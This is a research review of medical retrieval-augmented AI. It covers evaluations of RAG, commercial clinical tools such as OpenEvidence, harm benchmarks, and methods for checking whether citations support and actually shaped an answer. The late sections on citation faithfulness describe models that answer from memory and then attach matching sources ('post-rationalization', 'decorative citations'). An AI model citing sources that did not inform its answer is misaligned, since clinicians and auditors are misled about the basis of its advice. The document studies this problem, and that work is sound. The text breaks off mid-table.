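### How far the results apply

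Both models date from 2024. A bad passage may cause fewer errors in a stronger model, and the study provides slight evidence of this. Llama's statements were true 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. But a stronger model can also answer more questions correctly without documents, so it has less to gain from them. Recent models still have difficulty choosing evidence, as Claude Opus 5's incomplete quotations in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues show.

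Nobody appears to have repeated the full expert evaluation with 2026 models, or with agents that can search again when the first results are poor. Such an agent might detect that its results are about a film instead of a plant, but it is less clear that it would detect a plausible limit for prolactin that does not apply.

The expert annotations cover only one retriever, MedCPT. On the exam questions, Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model, Qwen3, and none of the three was best on all five sets, so MedCPT alone is unlikely to have caused the inconsistent results.

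The experts also disagreed fairly often about what was true. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.926 for matching references to passages, 0.757 for relevance and 0.742 for completeness, but only 0.512 for factuality. The researchers point out that the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict expert would have marked down the answers with and without retrieval alike. That makes the comparison fairer, but differences of less than 2 points are still small when the measure is this uncertain. The models' word choice was also partly random, so a second set of answers might have produced a somewhat different result.

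The paper's discussion seems to attribute Llama's results to GPT-4o. According to the discussion, GPT-4o's completeness fell by about 8% on patients' questions and 3% on exam questions. Those figures average close to the 5.4-point loss reported for Llama, and far from the 0.4 points reported for GPT-4o.

The choice of questions probably matters more than any of this. Most of these questions concern established medicine, which the models could easily have learned in training. A hospital has more reason to use RAG for its own protocols, or for a drug approved last month. For a new drug such as the invented tavoridine, a model without documents can only guess the dose, and even a mediocre search might help. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did consistently badly on newly approved drugs. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) introduces a benchmark for cases that guidelines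 do not cover, where documents may also be more useful, and compares models with and without retrieved case reports.

### Reviews and tests that favour retrieval

Other evidence is more favourable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 251 studies and mentions a meta-analysis by Liu et al. (not the audit of search products by Liu, Zhang and Liang) of 20 studies, which concluded that RAG improved the performance of language models. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval, apparently from the same analysis. At that ratio, a model that answered 60% of questions correctly without retrieval would answer about 67% correctly with it.

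That gain is worthwhile, and it need not contradict the expert evaluation, because a pooled figure averages over many models, corpora and tasks. A study that asks questions about one guideline and searches only that guideline gives the retriever few chances to go wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages on every subject. Earlier comparisons of long written answers also had mixed results. Of three that Kim and colleagues cite, one found more complete answers with RAG, one found a decline of about 5%, and one found a decline from 3.47 to 3.27 on a five-point scale.

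*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested retrieval from medical textbooks on MedQA and also concluded that it can significantly improve exam results. The best setup combined embedding search with query reformulation and a re-ranking model. In both this study and the expert evaluation, the benefit depended on what the designers added to the basic search. In the expert evaluation, standard RAG lowered Llama's score on MedQA, while the version with both remedies raised it.

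Existing research also offers little evidence on the hospital documents for which RAG seems most useful. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 184 of the 229 studies that described their data source used only public data. Embedding search alone was by far the most common retrieval method. The embedding models were trained mostly on English text, so they may retrieve less accurately from patient records or guidelines in other languages. Only 24 of the 251 studies addressed safety, and 7 examined bias.

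Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers run a small set of test questions to decide whether to use RAG at all. In the longer term, they propose systems that search only when the model's knowledge seems insufficient. This might avoid some of the harm from bad passages, but answers written without a search could not be traced to a source.

### How developers usually test medical systems

Few developers could say at which stage their system loses evidence. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, examined 157 studies, published or posted between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, of healthcare systems that retrieve documents. Only 47 of the studies (29.9%) evaluated the retrieval separately from the final answer.

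| What the researchers evaluated | Studies out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved evidence | 47 (29.9%) |
| Safety, as a formal measure | 45 (28.7%) |
| Whether the evidence supports the answer | 41 (26.1%) |
| Whether citations are correct | 12 (7.6%) |
| How the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 (5.7%) |

The review's search terms included words such as "evaluation" and "benchmarking", so it may have missed papers that paid less attention to testing. If so, the shares in the whole literature could be even lower.

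Evaluators who test only the final answer can credit retrieval with an improvement that came from something else. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new system whose developers also changed the prompt or the answer format. Evaluators can also mistake a capable model for a weak one when the corpus is badly divided. In the table of must-have statements above, Llama's answers improved by 6.4 points where it used the right evidence and worsened by 6.5 where the search had found none, a difference that an average can hide.

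The quality of the judging is also often uncertain. People rated the output in 94 of the studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed, so another agreement score of 0.512 could easily go unnoticed in the other 68. Language models judged the output in 41 studies, 15 of which described any safeguard against bias in the judge.

Tests under working conditions are rare. In 140 of the studies (89.2%), researchers tested the system only offline, outside any clinical workflow. Seventeen included a workflow pilot or a user study, and only one of these checked whether the citations were correct. Two included a prospective clinical study and three included a deployment in real care, and none of those checked the citations.

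## OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in clinical use

Researchers have tested most medical RAG systems offline, but one, OpenEvidence, is already widely used in American medicine. Made by a company of the same name, it searches medical literature to answer clinicians' questions and cites its sources. A competing product, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the long-established medical reference UpToDate.

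### What outsiders know about the two products

Both tools draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. EMARKETER, a market research company, puts OpenEvidence's corpus at 35 million peer-reviewed pieces. MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* lists content partners including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (which publishes cancer guidelines) and the Cochrane Library (a collection of systematic reviews). An auditor can't tell from the total and the partner list which journals are missing, how much of the corpus is full articles rather than abstracts, or what happens when a journal retracts a paper.

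The architecture, underlying language model and training method of both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are undisclosed, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Quinnipiac University's library says it doesn't know exactly what is in OpenEvidence's training data or when the company adds to it. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, complained that she couldn't assess the tool's sources or search precision because she had no NPI, the number that identifies American healthcare providers. Access may have widened since then. An article copied to the discussion site SoylentNews in May 2026 reports that people who aren't doctors can try the tool without an account.

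Trying OpenEvidence would not give Kraft everything she wanted. A user can open the papers an answer cites, but the company does not appear to publish the rest of the audit trail, such as the passages that ranked just too low, the full prompt or the exact model version. It has announced a feature called "Why Was This Source Cited?", but while such an explanation may help a reader, it can't replace a log of the search.

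OpenEvidence's references seem to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors, but they did not assess whether the references supported the clinical claims.

The total averages about 33 citations per prompt. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour to check a single answer, and few seem to try. According to the article on SoylentNews, most doctors interviewed by NBC News said they click on the sources only after an unexpected result. This is a second-hand account of some interviews, so it can't establish how common the habit is. If it is common, the errors doctors miss will be the ones that look plausible. The habit also matters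 because American rules on medical software depend partly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

### Who uses OpenEvidence, and for what

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of how American clinicians use the tool. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians entered between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians, and the others were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

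Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* The average user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5. Multiplying the latest figures gives nearly 28 million queries in June 2026, about a tenth of the total for all 30 months. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice averaged 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more.

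Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the queries were related to clinical decisions. Of physicians' queries, 33.1% were about treatment and management and 13.9% were about diagnosis. A language model sorted the queries, so the shares depend on how it classified them.

Physicians often asked about subjects outside their own specialty. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthetists' were on topics other than anaesthesia. Physicians mostly looked for studies and guidelines within their specialty, and for information about diseases and drugs outside it.

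A citation is harder to judge in an unfamiliar field. An endocrinologist would probably notice that the prolactin limit in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues did not fit the context, but an orthopaedic surgeon who opened the source might only confirm that it contained the number. The physicians who most need the tool's help will therefore often be the least able to notice its errors. Some queries outside a physician's specialty are still on familiar ground, since surgeons, for example, treat patients with diabetes every week.

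OpenEvidence supplied the data, with identifying details removed, and three of the study's authors work for the company. It did not fund the study, which Harvard Medical School describes as federally funded. The company's involvement was hard to avoid because only it has the queries, but outsiders can't check the counts against another source. The study measured use, not accuracy. Anupam Jena, its corresponding author, said there was still limited information on how AI affects patients.

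### A comparison with general-purpose models

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The companies behind general models offer an API, an interface through which a program can send hundreds of questions automatically. The clinical companies typically do not, so the researchers entered every question by hand, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

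The comparison had three stages. The first used 500 multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations released by OpenAI. A panel of three AI models judged the answers. For the third, the researchers chose 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked their hospital's internal version of GPT. Each answer was rated by three of twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written it.

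TechTarget gives these results:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench, out of 100 | Physicians' real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | Higher group |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | Higher group |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | Higher group |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | Lower group |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | Lower group |

On MedQA, Claude answered 451 questions correctly and OpenEvidence 448, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much wider. The general models did better on most of the real questions, as well as on average. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results.

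In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that the physicians judged clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, none of which covers citations. MedQA scores only the choice of answer, and neither Spichak, Palmer nor TechTarget mentions a citation check in the HealthBench stage. The study therefore measures answer quality rather than auditability, and a tool that came last in all three stages could still be the easiest to check.

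### The companies' objections and a rival study

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. It accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for an API to power their hospital's own medical AI and that the company had refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

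NYU has an interest in the outcome, since its doctors were developing their own clinical model and the paper suggests that hospitals build such models. The raters didn't know which answer came from which system, which gives some protection against bias. But it doesn't protect against a biased selection of questions, and OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the questions.

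The company's second objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, said the study compared a model that had the answers in its training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. The journal's peer reviewers had also raised the problem, and in response the researchers added the 100 real questions, which were not public. Contamination therefore can't explain the third-stage result.

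Peter Bonis, chief medical officer for health at Wolters Kluwer, told Palmer that AI judges tend to reward "family resemblance", meaning answers like their own. This is worth checking because GPT came first on a benchmark from OpenAI. UpToDate also called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published the rating criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set.

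Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who did not take part in the study, thought the physicians' ratings would favour the general models because they write more fluently. That fits the Stanford experiment, in which fluency and perceived utility rose together. She and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, still considered the real questions the most compelling part of the study.

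Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, about another comparison. Less than two weeks later, Palmer reports, Jean Feng and her colleagues released a preprint with the opposite result. Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and verifiability. Source quality and verifiability bear directly on auditing, but as Palmer describes them, they were physicians' ratings, not checks of whether each citation supports its sentence.

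OpenEvidence supplied the 600-plus questions, helped plan the data collection and paid the physicians. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company did not disclose its role, but Spichak found it described in the preprint's disclosure statement.

Feng suggested that the choice of questions and the rating scheme might explain the opposite results. The NYU physicians' questions were short, while those from OpenEvidence's users were much longer. In each study, the questions came from people who used one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did better. Doctors may learn to phrase questions to get the best answers from the tool they know. A fairer comparison would mix questions from both groups of users and let neither side choose them.

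### Measuring potential harm in NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, focused on how often a system's advice could seriously harm a patient. They based 100 cases on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists approved ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. The paper's July 2026 update covers 45 language models and four clinical RAG systems, and its main analysis includes 20 of the models and all four RAG systems.

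Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A system could err by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had put it in the severe category.

The main score combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of a system's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. The combined score is

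F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

with weights of 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. Suppose the ideal advice on tavoridine has three parts, which are to lower the dose (severe if omitted), check potassium (moderate) and take the tablet in the morning (mild). The weights add up to 33. An answer that omits only the time of day has a recall of 32/33, or 97%, while an answer that omits only the lower dose has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. If everything else in both answers is appropriate, their F₁ scores are 98% and 43%. Without weights, the two answers would have the same score.

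The RAG systems came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, their answers contained potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the four RAG systems were not statistically significant, so the study does not show which is safest. It did not test UpToDate Expert AI.

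More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which leave no citation to check. Wu and colleagues point out that a trusted but incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. However, the grading was strict, and the software often counted an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it.

That software consisted of language models that matched each answer to the experts' list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.804 versus 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement). General models had also written the first drafts of the possible actions. Any bias this created probably favoured the general models, which makes the clinical systems' lead more convincing.

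Contamination is less of a concern than in the *Nature Medicine* study because the researchers kept 70% of the cases private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they gave two models the answers to the public cases. Both models did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed this pattern.

The clinical systems did well in NOHARM, whereas standard RAG made answers slightly worse in the expert evaluation. NOHARM compares finished products, so it does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The clinical systems' makers also choose the underlying models and write hidden instructions for them, which could account for some of the lead. There is some evidence for this. Asking for complete answers raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical systems, which Wu and colleagues think already had carefully tailored instructions.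 Measuring the effect of search would require testing the same product with search turned off.

The method of access may also affect performance. The researchers typed some of the cases into clinical products by hand, and these results were worse than those from the API wherever they could compare the two. The tests took place at different times, so the products may have changed in between. Still, a doctor who uses the website can't assume that it performs as well as the API did in the study. The NYU researchers had tested the clinical tools entirely by hand.

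NOHARM has the same auditing gap as the *Nature Medicine* study. Wu and colleagues write that users value citations but that NOHARM did not explicitly evaluate them.

### What physicians did with the advice

The same paper includes a randomised study of 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine, emergency medicine and similar fields. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two cases, they could use ordinary references but no AI. For two more, the researchers provided a chat with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use any tool, including OpenEvidence.

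The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI. But physicians with GPT-5.4 still did worse than many AI systems alone, because they often left out appropriate advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers.

Most proposals for auditable AI rely on a clinician to catch the system's mistakes. This experiment found that clinicians can also discard correct advice. Citations might help them decide what to accept, but the researchers did not test this.

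OpenEvidence (2026) presented the study as proof of physicians' trust. When free to choose, physicians used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other external AI chatbots in 19.8%, or about 45 and 40 of the 202 responses in that part of the study. The comparison apparently leaves out the GPT-5.4 chat that the researchers provided. How often physicians use a tool also doesn't show how accurate it is. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans, and they treat that analysis as exploratory because the physicians who picked a particular tool may have differed in skill.

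### Grading the papers behind an answer

In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which rates the papers cited in an answer. In its announcement, the company gave as its reason that AI summaries tend to obscure differences in the quality of their sources. A reader may not be able to tell whether a sentence comes from a large randomised trial or a small observational study.

The software first checks whether the question is suitable for grading, and excludes simple definitions and requests for a summary. It then grades each cited paper from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance, according to TechTarget. An A means the evidence used rigorous systematic reviews, and a D can mean it comes from animal or other preclinical research. Palmer instead describes the letter as a grade for the whole response. A single grade for an answer with 33 citations could hide a weak paper that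 supports an important sentence.

The strength of a source is separate from whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose an answer states that tavoridine is safe in pregnancy and cites a rigorous systematic review of trials that excluded pregnant women. The review could deserve an A, but it doesn't support the sentence. Another answer might state that the drug stays longer in the blood of rats with damaged kidneys and cite an experiment that found this. That source might get a D, yet it fully supports the sentence. The doctor needs to know both the strength of the source and its support for the sentence, but a grade for the paper gives only the strength. EvidenceGrade's relevance rating doesn't establish support either, because a paper can be highly relevant to a question and still contradict the answer.

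Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) makes a related distinction between the quality of evidence and the quality of an answer. An answer based on sound evidence can still be incomplete or overconfident, and weak evidence can be useful if the answer presents it carefully. The argument holds even though Trip makes a competing search tool and so has a commercial interest in it.

OpenEvidence built its system on GRADE, a framework that over 100 organisations endorse. People who use GRADE begin by defining the clinical question, the population, the treatments to compare and the outcomes that matter most, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. They also consider whether the evidence is consistent across studies, which a grade for a single paper can't fully capture.

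EvidenceGrade is also much faster than human reviewers. It produces ratings in real time, while one team needed an average of 358 minutes per study to assess the risk of bias in randomised trials, a step in preparing systematic reviews, according to the GRADE Working Group's *The Time Cost of Rigorous Methods* (2026). EvidenceGrade's ratings may still be useful, since nobody could grade millions of answers by hand, but a hospital would want to see how often they match human experts' grades. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point and a complement to traditional reviews.

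Doximity, a competitor, has specialists review some of its AI answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias. OpenEvidence criticised such reviews because they happen "behind closed doors" and physicians have to take the result on faith. A visible grade for a paper is easier to question than a private review, but a specialist who reads the answer can notice that it misrepresents a good paper, which the grade can't show. The weakness of Doximity's approach is that it covers only some answers.

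### Faster and slower searches

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced four new models. Three of them let users choose between a faster response and a more thorough search. The times and descriptions in this table are the company's claims, as reported in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

| Model | Response time | Search and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Osler | Under 5 seconds | Default model for questions during patient care |
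| Sackett | About 30 seconds | More rounds of searching, a longer answer and often a request for clarification |
| Snow | About 5 minutes | Several rounds of searching and a full report on a complex case |

The fourth, Darwin, is for difficult cases and research, and only selected partners and researchers have access. The company says Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions in its test correctly, and reports 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Darwin's largest lead is therefore about six questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* also gives the company's scores for Darwin on MedXpertQA (72.8%), HealthBench Professional (82.7%) and NOHARM (87.2%).

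These claims fit poorly with what the company had argued in the summer, when Nadler rejected comparisons on public exam questions and OpenEvidence advised taking NOHARM "with a grain of salt". The September announcement does caution that the benchmarks test models working alone, whereas clinicians use these tools to support their own judgement. The company would prefer to judge an answer by whether it helps a physician make a better decision. It credits this standard to Feng and colleagues, apparently the San Francisco group whose comparison OpenEvidence had helped to run.

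More rounds of searching could reduce omissions, the most common severe error in NOHARM, because a later search can look for what the first one missed. But more searching doesn't necessarily improve the citations. When Onweller and colleagues tested research agents, the share of supported citations fell as the agents made more searches. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report no scores for citation support at any of the three speeds. Hospitals would need that figure most for Osler, because a doctor who can wait only five seconds for an answer is unlikely to have half an hour to check it.

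## Whether a citation supports the answer and shaped it

OpenEvidence's references seem to be real, but a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Even if it does, it may not have influenced what the model wrote. Existence, support and influence therefore each need a separate test.

### Looking up the reference

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to test, because anyone can look it up in a catalogue such as PubMed. Early chatbots often failed this test. For *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers looked up 162 references from a chat tool based on GPT-4 and could verify only 60 (37%).

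A newer model also did poorly. According to *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 49.34% of its citations matched the PubMed record in every detail. Some of the others may still refer to real articles, because the study counted a typing error the same as a seriously wrong detail. The researchers call their figure an upper bound on reliability, since they didn't check whether the articles supported the advice.

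Support is harder to check than existence, because a person or a program has to read the source.

### Checking medical answers one statement at a time

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a program called SourceCheckup to test on a large scale whether the sources models cite support their answers. The program generates questions like those people ask on medical forums and collects a model's answers with their sources. It then splits each answer into statements, and a language model judges whether the sources support each one.

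Suppose a system answers that a patient with a filtration rate of 25 should take 250 mg of tavoridine once daily and have a potassium test after a week, and it cites only the drug's label. SourceCheckup would split this into two statements, one about the dose and one about the test. The label supports the dose but not the test, so an auditor would know that the test needs another source. However, the statement about the dose has to include the patient's filtration rate. If it were only "the dose is 250 mg", the checker could approve it from a passage about other patients.

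The researchers tested seven models with 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Access to real pages was therefore not enough to ensure support, though these figures don't show how much web search helped, because one counts whole answers and the other counts statements. The later test by Zhang and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5 often quoted too little to support its claims, suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

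An answer can also be fully supported by unreliable websites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) presents a method that measures both support and source credibility. It splits an assistant's answer into small units, checks each against the cited pages, and uses fact-checking databases and media ratings to classify those pages as credible or not. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also considers whether a source is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on its date, the type of study and the population it covers. The prolactin limit that misled GPT-4o in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues would have failed the population criterion.

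### How far to trust the checker

The check on 58,000 pairs is only as reliable as the model that does it. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that seems to describe an earlier version of the study, reports that doctors reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources, and that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

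This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the model. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of the pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of the pairs, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The majority verdict is right on about 97%. A model that is right on 85% of the pairs would agree with that majority on 83% of them. This is higher than the doctors' 82% agreement with each other, even though the model is less accurate than each doctor. A fairer test would compare the model and each doctor with the consensus of the other doctors.

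A checker can also estimate a product's overall error rate fairly accurately but be unreliable on single sentences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cited sentences lack support, and the checker catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 supported ones. Its estimated error rate is 12.5%, close to the true 10%. But more than a third of its flags are false alarms, and 20 unsupported sentences reach the reader marked as supported. A hospital could use this checker to compare two products, but using it to decide which sentences a doctor sees without further review would be riskier.

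The same distinction applies to *MedCite* (2025), a framework for generating and testing medical citations. The paper reports that its evaluation results correlate well with experts' annotations, which supports using the method to compare systems. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* goes further by using fact-by-fact checks to improve the answers themselves, so a checker's mistake could change what the reader is told.

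The checker may also approve a statement because it matches what the model learned in training, regardless of whether the source supports it. Indirect evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, in which models did a different task, rating the reliability of news websites. Google's Gemini had an F₁ score of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address. GPT's scores were 0.79 and 0.77. The models could evidently do most of the task using what they had learned about the outlets in training.

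A developer could test a citation checker for the same problem by changing the dose in a copy of the source. If the checker still approves the original sentence, it isn't relying on the source. This test is most important for well-known drugs, because the checker may have already learned their doses, which it can't have done for a drug approved last month.

### Explaining alerts about money laundering

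Banks face a similar problem when software flags a customer's payments as possible money laundering. An analyst must quickly decide whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or escalate it for investigation, and record why. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that recommends one of the three and writes a rationale. It retrieves customer records, transactions, bank policies and similar past cases, each with an identifier that the model must cite. The model must also list missing evidence and any evidence against its recommendation.

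One study compared a language model without retrieval, the same design with retrieval, and a full version that also runs counterfactual checks. In these checks, the software changes a fact or removes a piece of evidence and queries the model again.

| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
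| Faithfulness when evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Precision of escalations | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Citation validity measures only the share of cited identifiers that exist in the retrieved evidence. The 0.62 for the system without retrieval is hard to interpret, because that system had no retrieved evidence to cite. The paper reports that a verifier in every language-model system rejected nonexistent citations and sent the output back for repair, but it doesn't explain how so many invalid citations got past the verifier. Because all these systems had a verifier, the results can't show how much it helped.

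Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and numbers they mention. This is a weaker test than entailment. A sentence in the rationale stating that a customer paid Company A $9,500 would pass even if the cited record showed that Company A paid the customer that amount, because the name and the number both match.

The third row reports a test of whether cited evidence influenced the answer. Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of cited evidence and ran the model again. To pass, the model had to stop citing the missing item and adjust its rationale or decision in the expected direction. The test was designed to detect what they call "decorative citations", which look like reasons but make no difference to the recommendation. The gain from 0.57 to 0.76 is the largest effect of the counterfactual checks, but part of it is expected because the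 full system runs similar tests on its own output before it is scored.

All the data were synthetic and less messy than real bank records, and the researchers also put together the policy documents and case summaries that the system searched. Even on this data, nearly half of the alerts that the full system escalated were not suspicious according to the labels. The names and numbers in most of its sentences matched the evidence, but its recommendations could still be wrong.

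### Right for the wrong reason

Two years earlier, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) had distinguished correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the system also retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The system has retrieved one document that says it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, it may have taken the answer from that document. It may also have generated the answer from its parameters and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader can't tell the two cases apart, because the answer and the citation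 are identical. If the model cites the document about nightlife, it has probably just matched the word "Berlin".

To test for such matching, the researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write answers with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took short phrases from its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", typically two to four word fragments long. They added each phrase, without context, to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The same statement appeared in the new answer in 63–70% of cases, so the researchers could see which passage the model now cited for it.

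| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| Passage the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |

The 57% figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation under the condition most likely to induce one. The abstract describes it as the share of citations that may be unfaithful, but it doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

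The experiment is better evidence that the model matched citations carelessly than that it answered from memory. The model may have taken the fact from a good passage and then also cited the passage with the planted phrase. Command R+ was somewhat prone to this because its standard prompt makes it write the answer first without citations and then again with them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and would need to examine its internal states to be sure.

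### Removing one document at a time

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tries to measure influence directly. The system keeps three results separate: answer correctness, citation fidelity (whether the answer cites the right documents), and resource influence (whether removing a document changes the output).

The questions came from HotpotQA, a public set in which each question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The set lists the articles that contain those facts. A small model with 3 billion parameters answered 53.5% of the 7,405 test questions correctly and scored 71.6% for citation fidelity. The model therefore often cited the right articles but still gave an answer that the software marked wrong. Citation fidelity compares only titles, so a citation to the right article counts even if the retrieved passage doesn't support the sentence.

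To measure influence, the software removes one document from the prompt, runs the question again and repeats this for every document. Ideally, it would compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. For a question q, a set of documents R and one document rᵢ, this would be

D(p(· | q, R) ‖ p(· | q, R without rᵢ)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if removing the document changes nothing. The software that ran the model didn't reveal these probabilities, so Faizan and Alharthi compared the finished texts instead:

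φ(rᵢ) = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc.

Here Δa is the fraction of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them. Δc is the same calculation for the cited documents. A document can influence the model without affecting this score. For example, removing it might lower a word's probability from 90% to 60%, and the model would still choose that word.

The system then labels each document. A cited document with a high score is labeled "used", and one with a low score is labeled a "hallucinated citation". The second label is misleading, since the document is real and may fully support the sentence. An uncited document with a high score is labeled "uncited influential". The cutoff between high and low scores is the median score for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

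The tavoridine question shows how a system can cite one passage when a different one shaped its answer. Suppose the search returns three passages. The first, from the 2025 label, contains two rows, "15–29: 250 mg once daily" and "30–59: 500 mg once daily", but a careless cut has removed the column heading. The second, from the hospital's protocol, states plainly that patients with a filtration rate of 25 should take 250 mg. The third, from a kidney guideline, discusses potassium. The system gives the right dose and cites the label.

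| Passages in the prompt | Answer | Cited source | φ of the removed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 250 mg once daily | Label | – |
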